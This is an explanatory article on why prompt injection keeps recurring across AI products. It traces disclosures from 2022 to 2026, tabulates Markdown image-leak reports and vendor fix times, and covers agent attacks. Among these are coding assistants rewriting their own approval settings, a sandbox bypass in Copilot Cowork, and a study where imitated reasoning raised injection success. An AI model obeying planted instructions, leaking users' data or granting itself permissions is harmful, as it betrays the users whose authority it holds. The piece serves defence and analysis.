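# Why the same prompt injection flaws keep recurring across AI vendors

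## What is prompt injection, and when is it the same flaw again?

Prompt injection is a security flaw in software built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker puts instructions into text that the software's owner or user meant only as material to work on, such as a web page to summarise or an email to answer. The model then follows those instructions as if they had come from its rightful user. Researchers have shown the flaw in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Slack and xAI, among others, and new cases have appeared every year since 2022. How far this record shows an industry failing to learn depends on what counts as the same flaw, and "prompt injection" is too broad a category to settle that.

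### How text becomes action

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens. To build a translation service, a developer writes a sentence asking for a translation from English to French, rather than translation rules, and the program pastes the customer's text underneath. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) found it surprising that one used GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, by joining strings of text.

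Today's products join more strings. The input to an email assistant may hold the developer's standing instructions, the user's request for a summary of the last five emails, and then the emails themselves. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the parts as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Labels mark off the parts, but they are tokens in the same sequence, and training only makes the model more likely to follow them. One of the emails might contain a line asking the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, an example Willison has used since November 2023 (*Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, 2025). Nothing in the sequence reliably marks that line as text to summarise rather than an instruction to follow.

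If the model could only write text, the worst result would be a strange summary, but tools let it act. The developer lists the functions available to the model (search the mailbox, send a message, fetch a web page) in the same stream, along with the format for requesting one. Ordinary software around the model detects output in that format, runs the function and adds the result to the stream, and the model continues from there. A model with tools attached in this way is called an agent. Every tool result can bring more outside text into the stream, and every tool request can have an effect in the world. The outlet is the feature through which a hijacked model does harm, such as a sent email, a network request or a shell command.

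An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out (exfiltration). As Willison later pointed out, the trifecta covers only theft. An agent that can delete files can do damage without being able to send data out.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

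*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which treats prompt injection attacks as a form of malware, divides them by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the application, who types something crafted to divert it. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in a page, document or email that the application will read later, and the user becomes the victim. Indirect injection also scales in a way direct injection does not, because a single poisoned page can reach everyone whose assistant opens it.

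Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. Willison (2024) objected to using the term interchangeably with prompt injection. The definitions from that post, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters in the forwarded mailbox example because forwarding mail violates no safety rule and is part of an email assistant's job. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls this misuse of an agent's existing permissions "capability abuse" and distinguishes it from bypassing refusals.

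Sources disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of common software risks many developers work from, describes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, as McHugh notes, while Brodt and colleagues treat the two as successive steps of a single attack. Willison keeps them apart because developers who take injection to mean jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model maker that doesn't concern them. The distinction also matters for studying why flaws recur, because a jailbreak mostly tests the work of the company that trained the model, whereas an injection also tests decisions about what the model can read and act on, and most of the known remedies involve those decisions.

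### The discovery, 2022 and 2023

The earliest known report of prompt injection was a private email that Preamble, an AI security company, sent to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Preamble reported that instructions hidden in text could divert GPT-3 when its only task was to classify that text. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour and that Preamble sent more examples the next day. McHugh, who works at Preamble, recalls that the team called the problem "command injection".

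Preamble made the exchange public on 22 September 2022, but Riley Goodside had already posted examples of the flaw on Twitter on 11 September. In them, the model obeyed a sentence inside the text it was meant to translate instead of translating it, even when the prompt warned it to expect such tricks. Willison, who claims credit for the name but not the discovery, called the flaw "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a form is run as a database command. Within the week, strangers were using it to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot post absurd and threatening replies. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an early survey from the security firm NCC Group, also places Jon Cefalu of Preamble first, in May, and Goodside second, in September.

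In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect version, which shifted the danger from a chatbot's owner to its users. The 2022 episode had already shown a pattern that later cases repeat. One vendor had a written report of the flaw for more than four months, but developers building on its model had to find out from Twitter.

### Three kinds of repeat

Two prompt injection incidents can be "the same" because they share a root cause, which is the model's inability to separate instructions from data reliably. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy published an attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, in which hidden instructions in a source document altered the user's new document and copied themselves into it. Microsoft had received 144 days' notice. Willison reported, without surprise, that there was still no mitigation covering the whole class of attack. Since nobody had a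 complete fix, the attack does not prove that Microsoft failed to learn from earlier cases. A repeat of the root cause may show only that no such fix exists, but it does call into question the decision to ship a product that depends on one.

It is more telling when a second vendor's product does harm through the same outlet, a feature that an earlier vendor already had to lock down. The standard example is the Markdown image leak, in which a chat window automatically loads an image from a web address that the model wrote, with private data in the address. An allow-list, a fixed list of permitted destinations, closes this outlet, though the model's weakness remains. In his trifecta post, Willison lists fourteen cases of data theft by injection between April 2023 and February 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outlet. Remedies were therefore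 publicly available. When the next company leaves the same outlet open, either it did not know about the remedy or it knew and did not act, and these two failures to learn need different fixes.

A flaw counts as the same one again only if the product shipped after the remedy was public, since a company that shipped earlier had no published remedy to ignore. The outlet must also be the same in a fairly strict sense, because a vendor that has restricted image loading may never have had reason to consider an agent that opens links.

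The remaining kind of repeat is a relapse, in which a flaw returns to a product whose vendor had already fixed it. Because the vendor already knew about the flaw, a relapse points to poor upkeep. A later release may have dropped the check, a new feature may have opened a way round it, or the original patch may have blocked the demonstrated attack without fixing the underlying flaw. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a relapse from a gap in the original design. Anthropic built the page-fetching tool in its Claude chatbot to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an attacker could not make the model build an address containing stolen data. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had found that the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, which was enough to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had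 already identified the problem internally, and it removed the tool's permission to follow those links. This was a relapse if the permission was added after the tool's first release, and a design gap if it was there from the start.

The three kinds overlap, because every repeated outlet and every relapse in this field also shares the root cause. A raw count of prompt injections is therefore a poor measure of how well vendors are learning. If new products kept adding new outlets, the total could rise every year even if no vendor repeated another's mistake.

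Security teams use two public catalogues to track vulnerabilities. A CVE identifies one vulnerability in one product. CVE-2025-32711, for example, is EchoLeak, a data leak from Microsoft's Copilot. The CWE lists types of weakness, and individual CVEs are assigned to those types. When two vendors make the same mistake, they receive unrelated CVE numbers, and only the CWE entry connects them.

### Two borderline cases from 2026

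A useful definition of prompt injection must exclude some attacks. In August 2026, Willison wrote up an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, under the heading of prompt injection. A reader objected that the model had run hostile code without following a hostile instruction, and Willison agreed that it was not a classic case. Two better-known incidents from that year can be classified the same way, by asking whether the model followed instructions in text that nobody entitled to instruct it had meant as instructions.

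The first concerns Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act inside a user's logged-in accounts. In late April, the security firm LayerX showed that another extension with no special permissions could send Claude any prompt, a flaw that became known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Another firm, Manifold Security, then found that the extension did not check whether the click that started a task came from a person or from another extension's script. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a forged click still triggered an approval box in the default mode, but the task ran silently for users who had switched on "Act without asking".

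This is not prompt injection by the definition used here, although Manifold classed it as indirect prompt injection and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presented it as one of four July attacks that share a single flaw. Under ClaudeBleed, a stranger's words reached the model as a prompt. After the May patch, the words were Anthropic's own and only the click was forged, so there was no untrusted text for the model to treat as an instruction. The behaviour was identical across three Claude models, and Manifold's proposed fix was one line of ordinary code. Nobody knows how to remove the root cause of prompt injection, so a flaw that one line can fix must have a different cause.

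This case still provides the same kind of evidence about learning as a relapse. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports that the patch changed which requests a caller could make but did not restrict who could make them. Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of the ClaudeBleed problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked its internal report resolved before 9 June, yet the version of 7 July contained the same code, and The Hacker News found neither a CVE nor an advisory as of 14 July. "Relapse" is slightly too strong a word because the hole never fully closed, so "unfinished repair" is more accurate.

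In the other case, Meta had given an AI support assistant the power to attach a new email address to an Instagram account and start a password reset. Attackers asked it to do this for accounts that were not theirs, and it did. 404 Media broke the story in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The affected accounts included the Obama White House account. Meta reported in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April, more than six weeks before the company noticed. Meta then disabled the assistant and removed its access to account resets.

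Willison (2026) seems right that the Instagram hijackings hardly qualified as prompt injection, although The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* called the incident a prompt injection at its core. A support chat exists to take requests from the person typing. The attackers disguised nothing as data, and they had no need to override the developer's instructions if, as Meta maintains, those instructions permitted the reset. In its breach notice, quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta said that the assistant itself "functioned as intended" and that separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta has an obvious interest in that explanation. If its prompt had told the assistant to refuse unknown addresses and the attackers had persuaded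 it to accept one, this would have been direct injection.

Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, doubted that any fix would last, because such tactics "cannot be blocked as a class". Krebs on Security (2026) quoted a threat researcher, Ian Goldin, making the related point that callers have long tricked human support staff in the same way. Both are right about persuasion, since an attacker can always try another wording. But a program that compares the address offered with the address on file does not read the conversation, so wording cannot affect it. Adding this missing check would have completely fixed Meta's flaw, whereas the root cause of prompt injection has no known complete fix.

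## How often has the flaw appeared, and in whose products?

The Markdown image leak is the best case for counting repeats, because the way the data gets out and the fix have both stayed the same since 2023. The image's address contains the private text, so just by loading the image, the browser sends that text to the attacker's server, which logs it. The fix is an allow-list of image hosts, which stops the browser from making that request.

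### The image leak, 2023 to 2026

Most of the early public record comes from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red. He reported the leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI the next day. Within a week, Willison linked to a public demonstration against ChatGPT by Roman Samoilenko. Microsoft released a fix in June that let the chat window load images only from a few Microsoft hosts, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. From that summer, any vendor building a chat product could read about both the leak and a working fix.

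Other vendors blocked data leaks in different ways, all reported by Embrace The Red. Claude began requiring a click before it displayed an image (*Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*). In Azure AI Playground, a Microsoft page where developers try out models, the fix seems to have been one added space that stops the page from treating the text as an image (*Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*). Google stopped displaying live links and images in a similar developer tool (*Google Cloud Vertex AI*). Amazon Q for Business, an office assistant, leaked data through a link that the user had to click, and Amazon replaced web addresses with a short notice (*AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*). These are all small changes to the code that displays an answer, and they work regardless of what the model outputs.

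Google's Colab AI, a coding assistant inside an online notebook, had a weaker safeguard. Its hidden instructions asked the model not to display images, and Rehberger got past them by rewording the request. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) raises the possibility that those instructions were meant to stop leaks. If so, someone on the team knew about the danger and still relied on the model to prevent it. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, did have an allow-list, but the list included a Google host on which anyone could run scripts. The leak described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* therefore went through a permitted host, as later leaks such as EchoLeak did.

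OpenAI resisted fixing the flaw the longest. It first marked the report "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. In December 2023, ChatGPT's web version began checking with an OpenAI server that an image address was safe before loading it. Rehberger welcomed the change in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, but some images from his test server still loaded, and the iPhone app had no check. He reported ways around the check in October 2024, and Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* found that some still worked in August 2025.

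Writer, which sells AI writing tools to companies, at first denied having a security problem, arguing that real customer accounts could not reach websites. The security firm PromptArmor replied that paid accounts had the same flaw, and its *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) made the case public. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, Slack called the evidence insufficient when PromptArmor showed that Slack's assistant could leak private messages through a link. After publication, Slack said it had deployed a patch, according to ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* (2024).

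Even vendors that accepted a report could be slow. Google confirmed the leak in NotebookLM, its document assistant, but fixed it only after Embrace The Red published *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*. GitHub told Rehberger that it was already tracking the flaw in its coding assistant, Copilot Chat (Embrace The Red, *GitHub Copilot Chat*). GitHub had blocked images from untrusted hosts by the time Willison (2024) wrote about the flaw in June, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. In August 2024 Rehberger found the leak in Google AI Studio for a second time and could not tell whether an old fix had lapsed or had never covered that variant (Embrace The Red, *Google AI Studio*).

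Willison logged the same leak in Claude's iPhone app in December 2024 and in GitLab Duo, another coding assistant, in May 2025. Nudge Security dates a further leak from Copilot Chat to June 2025, after which GitHub turned off image display there entirely. PromptArmor reported the original version of the leak to Hugging Face that December, got no reply and published *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*. Weeks later, the leak appeared in Notion's assistant, which saved the model's edits to a document before the user had approved them. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* says an outside triage service had stopped the report before Notion saw it, and Breached.Company's *The Lethal Trifecta Strikes* supplies the dates.

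In May 2026 the leak appeared in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's mail, Teams messages and stored files. Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork would ask permission before sending an email or posting a message, but it did not ask when the recipient was the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that used this exception. PromptArmor hid instructions in a skill, a file of reusable directions that users often download. The agent then sent its own user a message containing an outside image. When the user opened the message, the image request carried links that let anyone download the user's files. The attack succeeded in all five trials, and it also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which PromptArmor counted among the state-of-the-art models. The image loaded in Teams or Outlook, so securing only the chat window would not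 have stopped the leak. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, wrote that stopping data from getting out remained the biggest challenge in designing agents.

A few days later the security firm Permiso published ChatGPhish, an attack in which ChatGPT loaded images and displayed clickable links from a web page it had just summarised. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) describes a fake security alert and a QR code, both appearing inside ChatGPT's own reply. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the images also revealed the reader's IP address and browser details, which is much less than the contents of a conversation. The attacker chose the image address in advance, and in the published demonstrations the model does not add private text to it. ChatGPhish is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT still loaded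 outside images, but weaker evidence that the theft of 2023 still worked.

| Product (vendor) | Report | Vendor's response | Fix | Days to fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 Apr 2023 | Accepted | 15 Jun 2023 | 68 | Embrace The Red |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 Apr 2023 | "Won't fix" | First, partial: by 21 Dec 2023 | 256 at most | Embrace The Red; Willison |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 Jul 2023 | Accepted | 26 Jul 2023 | 14 | Embrace The Red |
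| Azure AI Playground (Microsoft) | 24 Jul 2023 | Accepted | 13 Sep 2023 | 51 | Embrace The Red |
| Vertex AI (Google) | 30 Aug 2023 | Accepted in 22 minutes | By 19 Oct 2023 | 50 at most | Embrace The Red |
| Bard (Google) | 19 Sep 2023 | Accepted | By 19 Oct 2023 | 30 at most | Embrace The Red |
| Colab AI (Google) | 29 Nov 2023 | Accepted, no reward | Ticket closed Jan 2024 | 63 at most | Embrace The Red |
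| Writer (Writer) | 29 Nov 2023 | Not a security issue | By 19 Dec 2023 | 20 at most | PromptArmor |
| Amazon Q for Business (Amazon), link | 4 Dec 2023 | Accepted | 29 Dec 2023 | 25 | Embrace The Red |
| NotebookLM (Google) | 4 Dec 2023 | Accepted, no fix before publication | By 19 Apr 2024 | 137 at most | Embrace The Red |
| Copilot Chat (GitHub) | 25 Feb 2024 | Accepted, already tracked | By 16 Jun 2024 | 112 at most | Embrace The Red; Willison |
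| AI Studio (Google), second time | By 7 Aug 2024 | No date offered for a fix | Within 24 hours of a public post | Unknown | Embrace The Red |
| Slack AI (Slack), link | 14 Aug 2024 | Evidence insufficient | Patch announced after publication | Unknown | PromptArmor; ITPro |
| HuggingChat (Hugging Face) | 1 Dec 2025 | No reply | None by publication | None | PromptArmor |
| Notion AI (Notion) | 24 Dec 2025 | "Not Applicable" | By 8 Jan 2026 | 15 at most | PromptArmor; Breached.Company |
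| ChatGPT (OpenAI), ChatGPhish | 29 Apr 2026 | Not reproducible, not applicable, then duplicate | None by publication | None | Expert Insights |
| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | Published May 2026 | None public | None by publication | None | PromptArmor |

Eleven of the cases up to mid-2024 have both a report date and a fix date, though several of the fix dates are only the latest possible dates. The median time from report to fix was about 50 days. Fixes did not get faster as vendors gained experience with the flaw. The two longest waits after ChatGPT's were for NotebookLM and Copilot Chat, and Rehberger reported both about half a year after vendors began fixing the leak.

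Engineering difficulty doesn't explain the delays. Google fixed AI Studio within a day of Rehberger raising the flaw on X with Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee. Writer, NotebookLM and Notion all had a fix within five days of publication, so the slow part for them was deciding to act.

If a case counts as a repeat only when the product shipped after the remedy was public, fewer of these cases qualify. Bing Chat and ChatGPT came first, Bard had an allow-list, and Amazon Q and Slack leaked through links. Some of the others may have launched before the summer of 2023. Copilot Cowork is a clearer repeat, because the leak appeared in it almost three years after Microsoft restricted images in Bing Chat.

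### From chat windows to agents

An agent can leak data without displaying anything. Rehberger showed this in May 2023, when ChatGPT had just gained plugins, which connected it to other services. Willison recounts that a hostile web page made ChatGPT fetch the user's latest email through one plugin and send a summary out through another, so blocking images would not have prevented the leak.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, had the same problem in February 2025. It usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but some web pages transmit text as it is typed. Rehberger used such a page to extract a private email address from a logged-in account, according to Willison. In May 2025 two other researchers got an agent to reveal the names of private projects through GitHub's official connector, which gave a model both access to those projects and the ability to publish.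 Each connector or browser feature can open a separate path for leaking data, and each can lack the control needed to block it.

In August 2025 Rehberger published one report a day under the title The Month of AI Bugs. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarised the first fifteen. They cover ChatGPT, the coding tools Codex, Cursor, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules, and a connector from Anthropic that gives models access to files. The old image outlet figures in four of the fifteen, those on ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin and Jules. Most of the rest depend on things a chat window cannot do:

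- Devin had no protection against injected instructions to run commands, and an attacker could use one of its tools to open the machine it ran on to the internet.
- OpenHands would download and run a hostile program presented as a support tool.
- Claude Code asked for approval before most commands, but its makers had pre-approved several network lookup tools that can carry data out.
- Amp and GitHub Copilot could edit the settings that decided which actions needed approval, so a hijacked agent could grant itself permission.

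The Anthropic connector had a more ordinary flaw. It checked folder paths carelessly, which would have been a bug in any program.

Rehberger calls the typical attack sequence the "AI Kill Chain". An injected instruction reaches the model, the model misuses authority its user gave it, and the software automatically carries out the resulting tool request. A person is supposed to approve the request before that last step, which is why the editable settings in Amp and Copilot were so damaging.

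Many vendors had not fixed the problems within the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger allowed them. Willison guesses that they mostly left open the flaws whose repair would have made the tool much less useful. That fits the difference between chatbots and coding agents, since a chatbot loses little when it stops loading images from strangers' servers, but a coding agent is of little use if it cannot run commands or download anything. The image leak may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly vendors will close the leaks in agents, because fixing it took away unusually little usefulness.

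The flaw that lets an assistant change its own settings has already recurred. In May 2026 The Hacker News described SymJack, an attack published by the security firm Adversa AI, in which a hostile code project led coding assistants to overwrite their own configuration and later run an attacker's program with the user's full privileges. Rehberger had publicised the lack of much the same control nine months earlier, by which time Amp had already fixed its version. Adversa's companion finding, TrustFall, is less clearly prompt injection, because the project's own configuration started a hostile program once the user agreed to trust the folder, before the model had issued any tool call.

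Nearly all of these cases are researchers' demonstrations, but the compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, was a real attack. Cline's developers had used a model to sort bug reports on GitHub, where anyone can file one, and had not adequately separated that job from the systems that publish new versions. The researcher Adnan Khan made the weakness public on 9 February 2026, and Cline then closed the route. Eight days later, someone used a publishing credential that was still valid to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. People downloaded the release about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later. According to Khan, an attacker had found the test version of the injection and used it on Cline. The damage was small compared with what a malicious release could do, but it affected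 developers who had never opened the hostile bug report.

The self-copying instructions in Håkon Måløy's July 2026 attack on Copilot for Word could also reach people the attacker had never contacted. A colleague who later used an infected document as source material would expose their own work to the instructions. The instructions spread when Copilot wrote a document, which is what the product is for. Måløy demonstrated the attack in tests and did not report any spread outside them.

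PromptArmor found a second flaw in Copilot Cowork. Microsoft ran the agent's code in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to have no access to untrusted servers, but a file-copying service outside the sandbox would fetch any address supplied by code inside it. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026), an attacker could use that service to send in commands and collect mail and files, even after the user had pressed the stop button. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed a mitigation 56 days later, on 19 August. The published demonstration used a hostile script inside a downloaded skill, so it did not strictly need prompt injection, but an injected instruction could have exploited the same flaw.

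More reports about the same products appeared in the second half of 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described a way to steal data from Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, without a click by the user. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, covered a separate Rovo flaw, since fixed, that could be exploited starting with one crafted link. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that Microsoft had patched a Copilot leak that the security firm Varonis had named CoSnitch. On 5 December, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more related methods under the name ReLeak.

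### The limits of counting disclosures

Each demonstration against a working product proves that the product had the flaw, so a list of disclosures shows the minimum number of times the flaw has recurred and the order in which the cases were disclosed. The list is much less useful for estimating how common the flaw is, because it depends on who was looking. Of the thirteen cases in the table up to August 2024, eleven came from Rehberger and two from PromptArmor. A product that neither of them tested could have leaked data for years without appearing in the table.

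Commercial interest also affects which products researchers test. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, lists disclosures about products from IBM, Snowflake, Google and Anthropic, among others. Flaws in well-known products attract more attention, so large vendors are probably over-represented. This bias is no reason to doubt the findings themselves, many of which the vendors confirmed by fixing the flaws.

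The timing of disclosures is just as unreliable. August 2025 looks especially bad largely because Rehberger had decided to publish daily. Constantin counted four teams that broke AI agents within a ten-day period in July 2026, but that cluster could have come from weaker products, more researchers or the approach of the big August security conferences. It also included the forged click in Claude for Chrome, which was not prompt injection.

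The public record leaves out flaws that were found or fixed silently. GitHub already had the Copilot Chat flaw on an internal list when Rehberger reported it. OpenAI eventually marked ChatGPhish as a duplicate, which implies an earlier report that may never have become public. Rehberger wrote up the Colab leak months after Google had closed the ticket, partly because a product change had made injection more dangerous. Without that change, the fix might never have become public.

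Successes are even harder to see. A team that read about Bing Chat in 2023 and restricted images before launch would have left no disclosure behind, so the list could contain only failures even if most of the industry had learned the lesson. This matters more as the number of products grows. If there were a hundred times as many products and the same number of disclosures, the failure rate would have fallen by a factor of a hundred, assuming researchers searched just as thoroughly. Nobody has published the figures needed to check whether this has happened.

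The entries also differ in severity, so their total has no clear meaning. Rehberger rated the Azure and Vertex leaks as medium severity because neither product could yet fetch outside content and a victim would have had to paste in the hostile text. Copilot Cowork, by contrast, could leak whole files from a company's storage.

One early study, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Yi Liu and colleagues, 2023), did measure a rate, finding 31 of 36 applications, or 86 per cent, susceptible to its attack. Ten vendors, including Notion, confirmed the findings. But the testers typed in the attack themselves, and success could mean extracting an application's hidden prompt or using its model for free. The result shows how exposed applications were to direct injection in 2023, but it cannot be used as a base rate for the theft of emails or files.

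No one seems to have repeated that test on a comparably broad set of finished products. The nearest recent figure comes from an audit, reported by The Hacker News, that found at least one critical security problem in 534 of 3,984 downloadable agent skills (13.4 per cent). That count includes malware and exposed passwords as well as prompt injection, and skills are add-ons rather than products. Microsoft's internal testers had examined a more suitable sample of 100 generative AI models and products by January 2025, but the paper Willison reviewed contains eight general lessons and no failure rate for injection.

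## Why can it not be fixed once and for all, as SQL injection could?

Programmers already had a fix for SQL injection when Willison named prompt injection after it. Both flaws arise when a program combines its own instructions with untrusted text, but the fix for SQL injection depends on a property of databases that language models lack.

### What a parameterised query does

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose a library's website lets staff look up loans by surname. A careless developer writes the command with a gap in it, and the program pastes in whatever the librarian types. For a member called Smith, the database receives this:

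`SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show the database where the surname starts and stops. A member called O'Brien breaks the page:

`SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The apostrophe closes the quotation early, so the database takes "O" as the surname and tries to process the remaining letters as part of the command. This only causes an error, but the librarian has accidentally put text where the developer's commands belong. Someone who did so deliberately could add a command to read or change other records.

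A developer could try to catch troublesome characters before they reach the database. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI describe such filtering as brittle and often easy to bypass. They recommend parameterised queries instead. The developer sends the command with a placeholder where the surname should go, and sends the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it handles the surname, so nothing in the surname can change that structure. It treats O'Brien as seven characters to compare with the names on file. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced this feature in 2004.

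The method works because the database never has to interpret the surname. A model summarising an email must interpret the email with the same machinery that interprets the request for a summary. Even the labels around the email are tokens in the same sequence, so a language model has no equivalent of the placeholder.

### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, technical director David C warned that experienced web developers often assume the two flaws work alike and so expect the same kind of fix.

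He argues that SQL injection can be fixed because instructions and data differ in kind. An instruction is something the database does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query, so a fix can enforce the difference. He says the same of cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a stranger's text as code, and of buffer overflows, in which data spills into memory that controls the program.

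His next premise is that a language model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. Nothing in that process distinguishes data from instructions, so a fix has no existing boundary to enforce. Developers can look for suspicious text, train the model to prioritize its instructions, or mark outside material as data, but David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and that designers should therefore limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

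He prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, for the design problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote it, and the company lost its billing records.

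The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company, but no way to specify which it was using. Hardy noted that the code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. An email assistant is in much the same position once it can send mail, since it has its user's authority and also takes in text from strangers.

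Hardy's problem could be solved because the compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate operations, so a redesign could attach the right permission to each. He proposed replacing file names with references that identified a file and carried permission to write to it. The user would have had to supply such a reference for the billing file, and would not have had one. A language model's output depends on both the user's request and the stranger's sentence, and a tool request does not show which of them prompted it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable".

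David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. Under one rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not search the user's files, because the stranger could not. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Designs that isolate untrusted text try to preserve more of those capabilities. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

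The practical advice is sound, but the fact that models predict the next token doesn't rule out their learning to separate a user's words from a web page's words. Models learn to tell French from English well, though nobody built that distinction into them, and they might in principle learn this one just as reliably. Nothing guarantees that they will, and only experiments can show whether training has produced the separation.

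### How models tell roles apart

The vendor's software labels each stretch of text in a model's input with a role tag, which shows whether the text came from the developer, the user, a tool such as a web browser, or the model itself. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, and that reasoning has its own tag. A model is supposed to obey the user and treat tool output as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on the tags or on how the text sounds.

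In their main test, the researchers sent 313 harmful requests from a standard set to six OpenAI models, including three versions of GPT-5. The plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time. The researchers then added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified compliance. Although this text was still tagged as the user's, success rose to between 17 and 52 per cent on the GPT-5 models and above 80 per cent on the other three. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not evaluating the argument.

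To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers had another model reword the added text, which kept the argument but removed the phrasing typical of a model's reasoning. Average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The tag was identical in both versions, so the drop came from the change in style.

These were harmful requests typed into a chat, so the test was closer to jailbreaking than to hijacking an email assistant. In a separate test, closer to hijacking, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26 per cent. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on all the models.

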